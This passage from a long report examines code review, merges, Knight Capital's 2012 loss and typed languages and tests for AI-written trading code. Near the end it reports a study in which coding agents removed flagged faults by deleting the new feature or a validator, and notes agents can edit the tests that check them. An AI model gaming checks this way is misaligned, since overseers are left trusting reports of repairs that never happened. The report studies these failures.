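SmartBear interpreted low defect density in two ways. In large reviews, it took it as a sign that reviewers were missing defects. Density was also very low in the 15% of reviews where the author had annotated the change beforehand. After checking a sample of 300 of these, SmartBear concluded that the authors had found their own mistakes while writing the notes. But the summary gives no statistical methods or controls and refers readers to SmartBear's book for them. The data are consistent with people reading long diffs badly, but they can't establish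 400 lines as the boundary.

Other evidence also favours small changes but doesn't establish a specific size limit. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, Bosu, Greiler and Bird analysed 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects and found that the share of comments useful to a change's author fell as the number of files in the change rose. A useful comment may be about a variable's name, though, so this doesn't measure how many faults reviewers caught. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites two earlier studies in which review worked better on smaller changes, and a developer who put their own limit at 50 lines.

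The order of files in a review also affects which bugs are found. In an experiment with 106 people, Enrico Fregnan and colleagues found that reviewers were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file listed than in the last. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so in a long diff `send_order.ml` gets less attention than `colours.ml`.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, who recount that experiment, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 changes to open-source projects, each touching at least two files. Every additional file went with 8.7% lower odds that a given file received any comment. Over ten extra files, that compounds to odds about 40% as high. They also checked which files turned up later in a bug fix, and here small changes did not come out best:

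| Files in the change | Share of files later involved in a bug fix |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | over 60% |
| 10 | 35% |
| more than 20 | over 59% |

Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give the reviewer too little context. However, the bug measure is loose. It counts well over half of all files as buggy, probably because busy files change often for any reason. The drop at ten files is also so steep that a few unusual projects might explain it. Rahman and colleagues call the associations modest and do not recommend ten files as a target.

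Unlike these studies, *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) compared reviews of the same change whole and in pieces. The researchers planted three faults in changes to a small Java game, then had 28 professional developers and students review the changes. Half reviewed them as one block, and the other half as two separate changes, a reorganisation of existing code and a new feature.

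Splitting the change did not help reviewers find the faults. Those who saw it as one block found 20 out of 42, and those who saw it in two pieces found 17, a difference well within chance. Review took about 13 or 14 minutes either way. The group with the split version raised fewer false alarms, one compared with six for the other group. They also suggested more improvements, 19 compared with seven, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

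With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The change was also short enough to read in 15 minutes, so nobody ran out of attention. A trading firm has decent reason not to give its reviewers thousand-line diffs, but little reason to think that splitting a 200-line change into four 50-line pieces will help them find more faults.

### When another change goes out first

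A release contains what its reviewers approved only if nothing changes between the approval and the release. In a firm with many programmers, something usually does. Jane Street explained the problem with three invented colleagues, and the limit check can stand in for their code. Bob starts from the current release and makes the check count open purchases. Alice reads his feature, which is 200 lines long in all, and approves it. This is the line that matters:

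```
- let may_buy s order = s.position + order <= s.limit
+ let may_buy s order = s.position + s.open_buys + order <= s.limit
```

Meanwhile Carla has renamed `position` to `holding` throughout the program as part of a feature that changes 400 lines. Her feature goes out first, so Bob now has to combine his work with hers.

Version control software merges two versions by comparing each with the version they both started from. If a line changed in only one version, the software takes that change. Bob and Carla both changed this line, so the software reports a conflict and Bob resolves it by hand. The right result is `s.holding + s.open_buys + order <= s.limit`. But Bob could lose his fix by keeping Carla's line, which compiles but ignores open purchases.

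Alice approved a feature that no longer exists in that form, and she has three ways to catch up.

| What Alice reads | Length | What she sees if Bob lost his fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's whole feature again, compared with Carla's release | about 200 lines | Nothing, because the line now matches Carla's and has dropped out of the diff |
| Everything that changed on Bob's branch since she approved it | about 400 lines | The lost fix, in the middle of Carla's renaming |
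| The difference between the diff she approved and the new one | a few lines | That part of Bob's diff has disappeared |

Rereading the whole feature is the obvious precaution, and here it is the worst choice. Alice would have to notice that something is missing from a text she thinks she knows. The last option is a diff of two diffs. If Bob merged correctly, it looks like this:

```
- - let may_buy s order = s.position + order <= s.limit
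- + let may_buy s order = s.position + s.open_buys + order <= s.limit
+ - let may_buy s order = s.holding + order <= s.limit
+ + let may_buy s order = s.holding + s.open_buys + order <= s.limit
```

The plus and minus signs in the left column show which lines were added to or removed from the diff. The signs in the next column belong to the diffs themselves. Alice approved the upper pair of lines, and the lower pair replaces it, changing only the name. If Bob had lost his fix, she would see only the upper pair.

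Four lines like these take practice to read, and real examples are harder. Jane Street wrote a tool that compares all four versions of the code (the old release, Bob's feature, Carla's release and the merged result) and shows a diff of diffs only where no simpler display will do. Henry said in Jane Street's 2017 talk that programmers often give up on a hard diff of diffs and review the feature from the beginning.

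Merging software can also lose one side's changes without reporting a conflict, because it has to guess which earlier version to compare against. The firm found it easy to construct such cases. The tool it used before Iron therefore always compared against the version the reviewers had started from, so that the release was built from the diffs they had read.

### Storing what each reviewer has read

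Most review tools record which commits a person has looked at. That record becomes unreliable when Bob rebuilds his branch on top of Carla's release, because new commits replace the old ones, and their content may be identical or completely different. Iron instead stores the content each reviewer has accepted for each feature as a diff, which the firm's programmers call the reviewer's brain. The diff starts empty, and Iron adds each change Alice accepts. She has finished when her stored diff equals the feature's diff. If they differ, the difference is exactly what she still has to read, whatever caused it.

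If Bob edits a line after Alice approves, the code no longer matches what she approved, and Iron requires her to read that line. Bob and the other reviewers likewise have to read Alice's change when she fixes something herself instead of leaving a comment. Iron blocks the release until everyone has finished, so the manager who signed a form on Friday would have had to accept the weekend's two corrections before Monday's release, though he could have accepted them blindly, as he did everything else.

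After a merge, Iron records that Alice approved the new form of Bob's feature, although she read the old form and then the difference. That is a fair inference if she understood both. From then on she also has to review the feature as a whole, because the original commits no longer correspond to anything. Henry called this a drawback and said the firm keeps its branches very small.

The drawback of this system is an untidy history. Henry types a single underscore as the description of each commit. He said that searching the history for the commit that introduced a bug, a standard way to trace faults, is extremely painful at the firm.

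Iron's record covers source code, but a trading machine runs a compiled program. Jane Street keeps a copy of every version it has installed, so it can go back to an earlier one when a release is faulty. Because an earlier version may have its own bugs, programmers can tag the commit where they saw a bug, and Iron treats every later version as having the bug until someone marks it as fixed. Before reinstalling an old version, they can look up which known bugs it contains.

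### Merges that succeed and still break the code

Now suppose that Carla doesn't rename anything. Instead, her feature changes a different file so that `open_buys` becomes open purchases minus open sales, because the traders want to see the net figure on their screens. So far, only the screen uses the number. Her reviewers approve the feature and it goes out.

Bob's feature, which uses `open_buys` in the limit check, shares no line with hers, so it merges without conflict. Its diff is identical to the one Alice approved, so Iron gives her nothing new to review. But suppose the firm holds 7,000 shares against a limit of 10,000, with open orders to buy 2,500 and sell 1,000, and the program tries to buy 600 more. The check calculates 7,000 + 1,500 + 600 = 9,100 and lets the order through. If every purchase fills before any sale, the firm ends up with 10,100 shares.

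Jane Street concedes that a reviewer cannot know that a feature still makes sense after a clean merge. The only principled remedy it sees is to stop all other releases during the review. If a review takes two hours, that allows four features in a working day, while Google's developers commit about 20,000 changes. Jane Street rejects this remedy and relies on types and tests to make bad merges less likely.

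How well they do this depends on the accident. If Carla had renamed a field that Bob used in a new file, the merged code would not compile. She changed the field's meaning instead, and the code compiles because both figures are whole numbers. An expect test that sets `open_buys` to 2,500 by hand also passes, since it never runs Carla's calculation. Separate types for gross and net quantities would stop the merge, because Carla would have had to change the field's type and Bob's line would no longer type-check. A property test would probably find the fault if its random events include sales. In either case somebody has to compile and test the merged code, since each feature was correct on its own.

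### Harmless steps that add up

Splitting a change can also hide a fault that none of the pieces contains. Take the risk manager who lowers the limit to 8,000 shares while the firm holds 9,000, and suppose the program's check then refuses even a sale of 500, because the firm would still be over the limit. A programmer fixes this, and a colleague builds on the fix, in four small features:

1. Every order gets a yes/no field called `urgent`, which nothing uses yet.
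2. Urgent orders skip the limit check, so that the firm can always sell off excess shares.
3. The module that sells off excess shares marks everything it sends as urgent.
4. The market maker starts sending its own orders through that module, which copes better with lost connections.

After the last step, the market maker's purchases no longer have a limit. The first two steps do not change the program's behavior, and the third affects only sales. The diff of the fourth need not contain the word `urgent` or `limit`. The people who review the limit check see only the second step, which has a sensible reason.

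The usual reply is that someone must read all the changes together and know their purpose. Chromium's *CL tips*, a guide for programmers working on Google's open-source browser, recommends a design document alongside a series of small changes. At Jane Street, every feature has a written description and a seconder who reads the whole feature. In this case, the description might say that only orders that reduce a holding may skip the check. A seconder who had read that description and all four diffs would have a good chance of asking what else goes through the module.

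But a seconder's duty covers one feature, so a chain of four could have four seconders. A firm that wants this protection should give the whole chain one seconder, who reads the combined diff at the end. If each feature is 150 lines, the seconder has to read 600 lines, having already approved most of them, and Jane Street's view is that people reread familiar code badly. Splitting the work into fewer features also helps. *Small PRs*, the energy software company SwitchDin's version of Google's guidance, warns against changes so small that their implications are hard to understand, and asks authors to include a use of any new function in the change that adds it. Under that rule, the first three steps would have been one feature, and a reviewer could have seen the exemption next to the code it was for.

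The reply fails when nobody planned the chain. If a programmer who has never heard of `urgent` adds the fourth step six months later, no design document connects it to the others and no seconder sees the whole chain. Accidental chains like this become more common as a firm makes more changes, whoever or whatever writes them. The reply also depends on an honest design document. Someone who wanted to get round the limit could choose the steps for that purpose and describe them misleadingly, and a reviewer who trusted the document would then be worse off than one who had never seen it.

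A rule about the outcome can catch the problem even if nobody recognises the chain. If a property test runs the market maker through random events and checks that no purchase takes the holding over the limit, it can fail at the fourth step, however long ago the other three were released.

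## What approval catches and what it misses

Several research teams have studied what code reviewers notice by reading their review comments. Most of the comments had nothing to do with whether the program worked.

### What reviewers comment on

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at an engineering design software company and 23 by students. They counted every departure from good quality that the reviewers agreed on. In both groups, over 70% of the findings concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, such as a vague name, a missing comment or a function in the wrong place. Only about 20% of the company's findings and 13% of the students' were functional defects, which can make a program do the wrong thing. The rest were false alarms.

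Code review finds fewer defects than programmers expect. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the 570 review comments they sorted concerned defects. Most of those pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and just six raised a high-level defect. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), also from Microsoft, reports that about 15% of comments indicated a possible defect and at least half concerned maintainability. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, a study of over 1,400 changes made during review, reports a similar pattern, with three maintainability changes for every functional one.

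The title of the Microsoft paper overstates what these figures show, because they measure the share of comments that concern defects, not the share of defects that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers at two firms each write 100 comments, and 15% of the comments at each firm point to real defects. If the first firm's code contained 20 defects and the second's contained 150, reviewers caught 75% of the defects at the first firm and 10% at the second.

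Estimates of the catch rate are higher. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite Boehm and Basili's estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, and say that earlier experiments found no consistent difference between review and testing in the number of functional defects detected. Entropic Thoughts, a blog that disputes the Microsoft paper, also cites 60%, with review adding 15% to working time. These estimates are old, though, and probably rest largely on formal inspections with preparation and meetings, so the lighter reviews that most firms now use may catch less.

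The samples also understate what reviewers contribute. At the engineering company, programmers had tried out their code before the review, so the obvious faults were already gone. Bacchelli and Bird took comments only from discussions that had at least two. If a reviewer wrote that `<` should be `<=` and the programmer fixed it without replying, the comment was left out.

A comment about maintainability can also prevent a functional fault. Mäntylä and Lassenius would have counted a request to give `pending` a clearer name as a naming issue, but that request might have exposed the mistake in the limit check. They also cite an experiment in which people took 36% longer to fix errors in the more poorly structured of two systems that did the same job.

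The engineering company's reviewers found no timing faults, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, but the code they reviewed did nothing in parallel. They also found no faults in supporting systems, such as wrong build settings or library versions, which Mäntylä and Lassenius think a reviewer is very unlikely to find by reading code. A trading firm has to worry about both kinds, because its programs send orders in parallel and run on many machines.

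### Whether reviewers understand the change

Reviewers can only notice faults in code they understand, and the Microsoft programmers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said understanding the change was their main difficulty. Survey respondents said finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review. Of these respondents, 91% said they took longer to review unfamiliar files. 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, and many explained that such reviewers went deeper and found subtler faults. One senior developer had often seen reviewers comment on formatting but miss security problems.

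A measurement by Czerwonka and colleagues supports these opinions. When reviewers had never seen a part of the code, the person who wrote the change judged 33% of their comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the figure was about 67%, and by the fourth it had reached the project's long-term average. The paper is a two-page summary of a talk and does not describe the method, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

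This supports Jane Street's use of standing file reviewers but doesn't weaken the case for including an outsider, because in these figures the author decides which comments are useful. An author who believes that `pending` means purchases might dismiss a newcomer's question about it.

Review tools give reviewers little help with understanding a change. Iron works out which lines each person still has to read. But in Jane Street's talk about the tool, Henry said it doesn't show what a change means, for example by comparing functions instead of lines of text. He also called code review one of the harder things he does as a developer.

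### Whether anyone refuses

No trading firm is known to publish how often its reviewers refuse a change, how many faults they find, or how many faults reach live trading after approval. Jane Street says that weekly releases made it easier to refuse a change, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether its reviews are strict or whether its programmers are so good that strictness hardly matters.

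The closest large study of approval is *Accelerate* (2019), from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams. It found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of releases that go wrong and need repair, according to a passage quoted by the software company Redgate. Teams with more approvals also released less often and in larger batches, and those releases were more likely to fail. According to Cambridge Network's *latest accelerate state devops report demonstrates growing performance improvements* (2019), the approval that harmed software delivery was approval by an outside board or a senior employee.

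DORA still recommends that colleagues approve each other's changes during development, and that automated checks detect problems early. A colleague reads the code while the author can still change it easily. An outside board typically sees a description of finished work, as the manager did with his Friday form, and must either sign it or hold up everyone who is waiting. Jane Street's seconder is the kind of colleague DORA recommends. The person whom the EU rules require to authorise an algorithm could be in either position, depending on whether the firm picks somebody who works with the code.

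The result is an association in survey data, and teams may have added approvals because their systems were already failing. It also treats all failures alike, whereas a trading firm might accept many small failures to avoid one that ruins it. Still, this evidence gives a firm no reason to expect fewer faults if it adds a signature without changing what the signer reads.

For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined the documents of ten firms that trade with their own money and met some of them. Most had a consistent definition of a material change and written procedures that made clear who was accountable for developing, testing and deploying an algorithm. In many cases, several parts of the business had to approve an algorithm before it went live. Some firms required a senior manager to approve every change, however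 small.

The FCA lists these approvals as good practice but does not report whether firms that used them had fewer faults. A senior manager who has to approve every change, even a corrected spelling mistake, will probably stop reading them. Two other practices on the FCA's list look more useful. Some firms searched for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial, so they at least checked how often their process failed. At some firms, compliance staff questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave in the market, and the FCA says they often provided significant challenge. At others, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to do this, so they could not have met the condition of understanding the change.

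An approver who doesn't read code relies on test results, and the quality of the tests varied too. The FCA praised firms that replayed past periods of market stress and added new ones as they occurred. Some firms' simulations were too simple or covered too few situations. Firms that bought algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some did not understand well how the algorithms had been developed. But all ten firms had adequate automatic limits on orders, and firms introduced algorithms slowly, with small pilot trades that they watched closely.

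The FCA describes its findings with words such as "some" and "most", so readers can't tell whether a weakness affected two firms or five. In its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA said it had used attestations, which are formal commitments from a firm's senior staff, with two of the firms and had made no further data requests since the review.

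A firm could privately measure how much its reviewers notice by planting known faults in some features and counting how many they catch. Iron lets a programmer lock a feature against release, so the planted faults need never reach the market. If reviewers caught 18 of 30, the firm could estimate the catch rate at between about 42% and 75%. That range is wide, but it would rule out both near-perfect review and review that finds almost nothing. Reviewers who knew about the exercise would probably read more carefully for a while, which would inflate the result.

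### Knight Capital's missed server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost money because of code that it thought it had replaced. The loss shows what can happen when the code that runs is not the code that was approved. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), gives the details. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

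Knight's program SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if Power Peg ran, it would keep trading after an order was complete.

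In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start for retail investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no setting that told SMARS which function to run. From 27 July Knight installed the new version on SMARS's eight servers over several days. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. In simplified form, the machines then ran this:

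```
seven servers:   if flag = yes then retail_programme order
eighth server:   if flag = yes then power_peg order
```

The exchange's programme began on 1 August, and orders arrived with the flag set to yes. Seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million on the unwanted shares.

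The new code in the 2012 diff was correct, so more reviewers would not have found the server that the installation missed. Code review helps only if something ensures that the servers run the approved code. The SEC says that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the loss, and Knight had no written procedure that required one. Servers can do this check automatically. Each server calculates a fingerprint of its program, a short value that changes if any part of the program changes, and trades only if it matches the fingerprint of the approved version.

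Reviewers could have questioned the reused flag, though. The diff would have shown that the change removed Power Peg and gave its flag a new meaning. Since Knight planned to install the new version over several days, a reviewer could have asked what the flag would do on a server that still had the old one. A reviewer in 2005 could have asked why SMARS still contained a function that nobody used. Reviewers often make maintainability comments like this. At Microsoft, 55 of the 570 comments were about removing unnecessary or unused code. The SEC doesn't say whether anybody reviewed either change, only that the SMARS group had no written procedures for developing or deploying code.

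Types might have helped indirectly. If the order had carried the name `Retail_programme` instead of a yes/no flag, and SMARS had rejected any name it did not know, as Jane Street's generated converters do, the eighth server would have rejected the orders. This protection comes from checking incoming data when the program runs. A compiler checks one version of a program at a time, so it can't detect that another machine has a different version.

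Smaller changes would have helped a little. Knight could have deleted Power Peg in one release and reused the flag in a later one. The eighth server would then have caused trouble only if the technician had missed it both times, but a technician working from an incomplete list could easily have done that. Knight did install the code gradually, the kind of caution the FCA praises, but the exchange's programme had not started, so no live orders used the flag during those days.

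An explicit invariant would have had the best chance of limiting the loss, and the natural one is that SMARS never trades more shares than the customer ordered. The SEC notes that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If the programmers had put that check in the new version, the eighth server would have lacked it. A check in a separate program between SMARS and the exchanges would have blocked the excess orders, whichever version each server ran.

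Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but like the faulty limit check, they ignored orders that were still open. They would not have stopped the orders anyway, because the unwanted shares piled up in an account whose $2 million limit was not tied to any automatic control on sending orders. Staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

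Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This restored the old version, including Power Peg, while orders with the flag were still arriving. Jane Street's practice of tagging versions with known bugs would not have warned them, because nobody knew that Power Peg was broken. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them.

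### Which practice helps with which fault

Knight's case combined several kinds of fault, and the four practices differ in which kinds they can catch. The ratings in this table are judgements, because nobody has compared how well the practices catch trading faults.

| Fault | Typed language | Required reviewers | Small changes | Explicit invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible state, such as an order both filled and cancelled | Strong | Some | Little | Some |
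| Wrong formula | Little | Some | Little | Strong if the rule is simpler than the formula |
| Breached limit | Little | Some | Little; a chain of changes can hide it | Strong |
| Wrong configuration | Little | Strong if settings go through review | Some | Little |
| Partial deployment | Little | None, unless someone checks the machines | Little | Some, from a separate check on orders |
| Bad market assumption | None | Some, from traders | None | Limits the loss only |
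| Interaction with other strategies | Little | Little | Can hide it | Strong if the rule covers all the programs |
| Unlawful strategy | None | Some, from compliance staff | Can hide it | Little |

Small changes do badly in the table because their main benefit, a diff that is easier to read and reject, isn't tied to any kind of fault.

Reviewers can check a change of settings only if it produces a diff. Review would probably have missed an earlier accident at Knight. In October 2011, the firm ran a weekend disaster recovery test with invented data. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using that data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticised Knight for making fixes only to that system, such as adding an item to a checklist, instead of asking whether it had enough controls against wrong orders in general.

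A bad market assumption can pass every test of the code. Suppose the market maker estimates a share's value as the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, $49.99 and $50.01. If buyers want only 100 shares at their price and sellers are offering 50,000 at theirs, the price is more likely to fall next, and $50.00 is too high. Because the program calculates the midpoint correctly, a programmer checking the arithmetic would have no reason to object, but a trader who reads the description might.

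Interactions between strategies are hard for reviewers to catch because they are asked to look at only one of the programs. For example, the market maker might offer shares at $50.01 while another of the firm's programs buys at that price, with both programs working as their reviewers approved. The firm then trades with itself and pays fees on both sides, and in some markets it may also have to explain the trade to a regulator.

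### Correct code and a disputed strategy

A program that does exactly what the firm intended can still get the firm into legal trouble, and Jane Street is in such a dispute. In July 2025, the Indian markets regulator, Sebi, accused the firm of supporting an index of bank shares by trading shares and futures while building up large bets against the index through options, and ordered it to give up ₹4,843 crore (about 48 billion rupees) of allegedly unlawful gains, as reported in Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*. Jane Street denies manipulation and says the trades were conventional index arbitrage, which profits from price gaps between an index and the contracts based on it, according to Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that Sebi lifted its temporary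 trading ban after the firm deposited the money in escrow, and that a tribunal has reserved its decision on the firm's request for more of Sebi's records.

None of these reports mentions faulty software. The two sides disagree about why the firm traded and how the trades affected the index. In October 2026, Sebi's lawyer told the tribunal that Jane Street should explain its strategies and its reasons for the trades. Jane Street's lawyer argued that shares in the index had sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the firm's positions. Mint adds that two earlier reviews, one by the exchange and one by a department of Sebi, reportedly found no proof that the firm had influenced the index to profit from its options. So people with the trading records seem to have reached different conclusions, and a reviewer with only a diff would have far less information.

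Suppose that at another firm one program buys shares and expects to lose a little on them, while a second program holds options that gain when the shares rise. The code for each program could be correct, and its reviewers could approve it. Anyone who sees both programs should ask whether the firm would buy the shares if it did not hold the options. The answer may be innocent, for example if the shares protect the firm against a loss on another position, but reviewers can't find it in the code.

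An invariant can enforce a substitute for the law, such as a rule that the firm never accounts for more than a tenth of the trading in a share on days when options expire. A firm might adopt that rule to lower its risk of breaking the law, but whether it followed the rule would not prove whether its trading was lawful.

The FCA found that some firms it reviewed focused on whether an algorithm worked, and considered the risk of market abuse more thoroughly in post-trade surveillance than in testing. At those firms, someone could approve an algorithm before anyone had looked closely at whether the firm should trade that way. The FCA wants firms to consider the risk of market abuse throughout development and testing. A firm with a tool like Iron could require a compliance officer's approval whenever a feature changes what a strategy is meant to do, just as Jane Street lets only authorised people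 release a change to its trading limits. The compliance officer would need a plain description of the strategy and the positions it affects, and would have little use for the diff.

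## Types, tests and proofs for AI-written code

The proof that a type checker is sound follows a program one step at a time, and no step depends on who wrote the program. If `send` accepts only a `checked order`, an unchecked one cannot reach it by mistake, whether a partner, an intern or an AI system wrote the call. The result of a test or a formal proof doesn't depend on the author either. This becomes more useful as firms let code be written by coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code, run tools and react to their output with little supervision. A reviewer can judge a colleague's change partly from years of knowing how that colleague works, but machine checks don't rely on that knowledge.

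The check must also stay unchanged after people approve it. A coding agent often has permission to edit the types, tests and specifications along with the rest of the code.

### Writing, compiling and repairing

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add an order status, `Pending_cancel`, for orders whose cancellation the program has requested but the exchange has not yet confirmed. The agent adds the status, and the compiler lists the case analyses that don't handle it. The agent adds a line to each and recompiles until the list is empty.

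In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) tested a simple version of this loop. They gave 16 language models 699 small programming tasks in C. Each model tried each task once without a compiler, then again with one. In the second run, whenever its code failed to compile, the model received the error message and another attempt, up to five in all. The share of programs that compiled rose by 5 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. On the tasks where the compiler helped, it cut calls to code that didn't exist by 87%.

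These figures show that the programs compiled, but not that they worked, since even a program that does nothing can compile. The researchers compared each program's text with a reference solution and ran no tests. The models were also small by current standards, so the gain for today's agents may be quite different.

*LACUNA* (2026) moves the loop inside a running program. The program, written in the typed language Scala, requests code from a model and specifies the type of the result it needs. The compiler then checks the model's code as if a programmer had written it at that point. A trading program built this way could request code that produces an order, and the compiler would reject code that produced text instead. But nobody would read the code before it ran, and the type would not show whether the order was sensible.

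### Checking types while the model writes

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that checks types while a language model is writing code, whereas a compiler normally checks only a finished version. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one according to its probability. Before accepting a token, the method checks whether any continuation could still give a program with correct types. If none could, it rejects the token and draws another. In one example, a model was about to pass a number to a function that takes text. The method blocked this, and the model converted the number to text first.

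They tested the method on short TypeScript functions with six openly available models. When the models wrote new functions or translated them from Python, compilation errors fell by more than half. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% for new functions and 5% for translations. One of the stronger models went from 79.6% to 81.8% on one set of tasks. Evidently, many programs that had failed to compile also had other errors, or gained them when the method steered the model toward different code.

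A year later, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same six models, but found that programs written without the method passed their tests more often in almost every setting (*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, 2026). The model that had gained two points with the method now scored 72.3% with it and 82.3% without it. Biagiola and colleagues blame the checker, which covers only part of TypeScript and so rejects some valid programs. For example, it does not let a function call another defined later in the file. When the checker blocks such a call, the model has to continue with text it had assigned a low probability, and it often produces rambling output until it runs out of time.

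The results seem compatible. Mündler and colleagues knew that their checker was incomplete, so they kept any program that compiled without it and used the method only to rewrite the failures. Biagiola and colleagues used it on every program. They also found that a complete checker, which they tested only for grammar, improved the results, most for the smallest model. The ordinary loop, in which the agent writes a program and then compiles it, avoids the problem of incompleteness because the real compiler accepts every valid program. A firm with its own version of OCaml would need a good reason to build a second, faster checker that covers the whole language.

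### Whether agents do better in typed languages

Recent comparisons don't isolate the effect of types, which would require giving the same agents the same tasks in one language, with and without type checking. *LoLBench* (2026) tested 28 agents on long tasks in large software systems. On average, they passed 46% of the required tests in Rust, 32% in Python, 22% in TypeScript and 6% in Java. Rust and Java had the highest and lowest pass rates, but both are statically typed, so static typing alone can't explain the order. The tasks also come from different projects, and the Java ones may be harder.

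In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) controlled for difficulty by using the same 100 programming contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked as agents and could run all the tests. They solved about as many problems in each language, except that one model did much worse in OCaml. But for the same problem, the agents produced between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python.

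The extra tokens came partly from agents repeatedly writing OCaml that did not compile. Agents have also probably seen far less OCaml than Python or Java. One public collection of training code contains about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. So the extra tokens may reflect unfamiliarity more than types. Contest problems also offer few chances for types to help, since each program is short, works alone and never changes. A trading firm would gladly pay for 69% more tokens if types prevented one serious fault, but this experiment can't show whether types would do that.

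The most favourable evidence for types comes from a single developer. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, compared two consecutive 28-day periods in one company's codebase. The developer used Anthropic's Claude Opus in the first period and switched to GLM in the second, a somewhat weaker model that the company ran in compressed form on its own machines. They counted how many commits were repairs, judging by words such as "fix" and "bug" in the description.

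| Main language of the commit | Repairs with Claude Opus | Repairs with GLM |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 50 of 79 (63.3%) |
| Python | 46 of 95 (48.4%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) |

The share of repairs rose by about 22 percentage points for TypeScript and 38 for Python. Peng and colleagues think that the TypeScript compiler caught many of the weaker model's errors while the agent was still working, so fixing them never needed a separate commit. That is plausible, but the team also ran a type checker on the Python code, so it was not really untyped. The TypeScript code was mostly screens and the Python code mostly servers, which fail in different ways. The agent software also changed along with the model, and the developer was the first author, who knew what the study was looking for.

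Peng and colleagues also say that the gap between the two languages was not statistically significant in either period. If the commits were independent, the GLM gap of 63% against 87% would be significant, since chance would almost never produce one that large. But one person's successive repairs to the same code are not independent, so a significance test is weak evidence either way. With GLM, 71% of the repairs concerned faulty logic, against 7% for syntax and types. Even if types explain the whole difference between the languages, they would not have caught most of the errors.

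### Repairing a fault by deleting the feature

Firms can also give agents feedback that doesn't come from types. Many of a firm's rules concern how its code fits together, such as a rule that strategies may send orders only through the module that checks limits. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested whether agents repair breaches of such rules better when a checker reports them. Three models of different sizes worked on 25 proposed changes to open-source projects, in which 31 faults had been planted. Each model worked on each change five times without the checker's findings and five times with them. The findings gave the location of each fault and the goal of the repair, but no solution.

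A run counted as a success only if the faults were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there. The findings raised the success rate from 26% to 69% for the smallest model, from 46% to 90% for the middle one and from 45% to 93% for the largest.

In 44 of 125 runs, the largest model, working alone, removed the fault by deleting the new feature. The faults were usually in files that the change had just added, so deleting the file removed the fault too. Without the condition about the feature, this model's success rate would have been 80% instead of 45%.

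The checker also reported when the agent had deleted a newly added file. This check reduced the number of runs in which the three models removed the feature from 19, 29 and 17 of 125 to 7, 2 and 0. It missed some removals because the file still existed. In 21 of the Python repairs, the agent deleted a validator, the code that rejects bad data, but kept the rest of the file. In a trading program, an agent might satisfy a rule about which modules may use each other by deleting a limit check that violates the rule.

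A checker's findings can also narrow what an agent looks at. One change broke four calls to a function, and the checker reported only one of them. The smallest model fixed only that call in four of its five runs, though it had fixed all four calls every time without the checker.

Wynter's company sells the checker, and the researchers had set it up with the rules that the planted faults broke, while agents working alone had to guess many of those rules. The study therefore shows that agents benefit from being told the rules, but it is weaker evidence for this product. The agents also had no compiler. In ordinary use, they would presumably have compiled their code and caught the fifty repairs that did not compile, all of them in Rust and C++.

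### Why Jane Street changed its mind about proofs

For 25 years, Minsky told people that Jane Street was not interested in formal methods, which include formal proof, outside special cases such as hardware design. He has now changed his mind, and in Jane Street's announcement of its formal methods team he gives three reasons, all involving coding agents.

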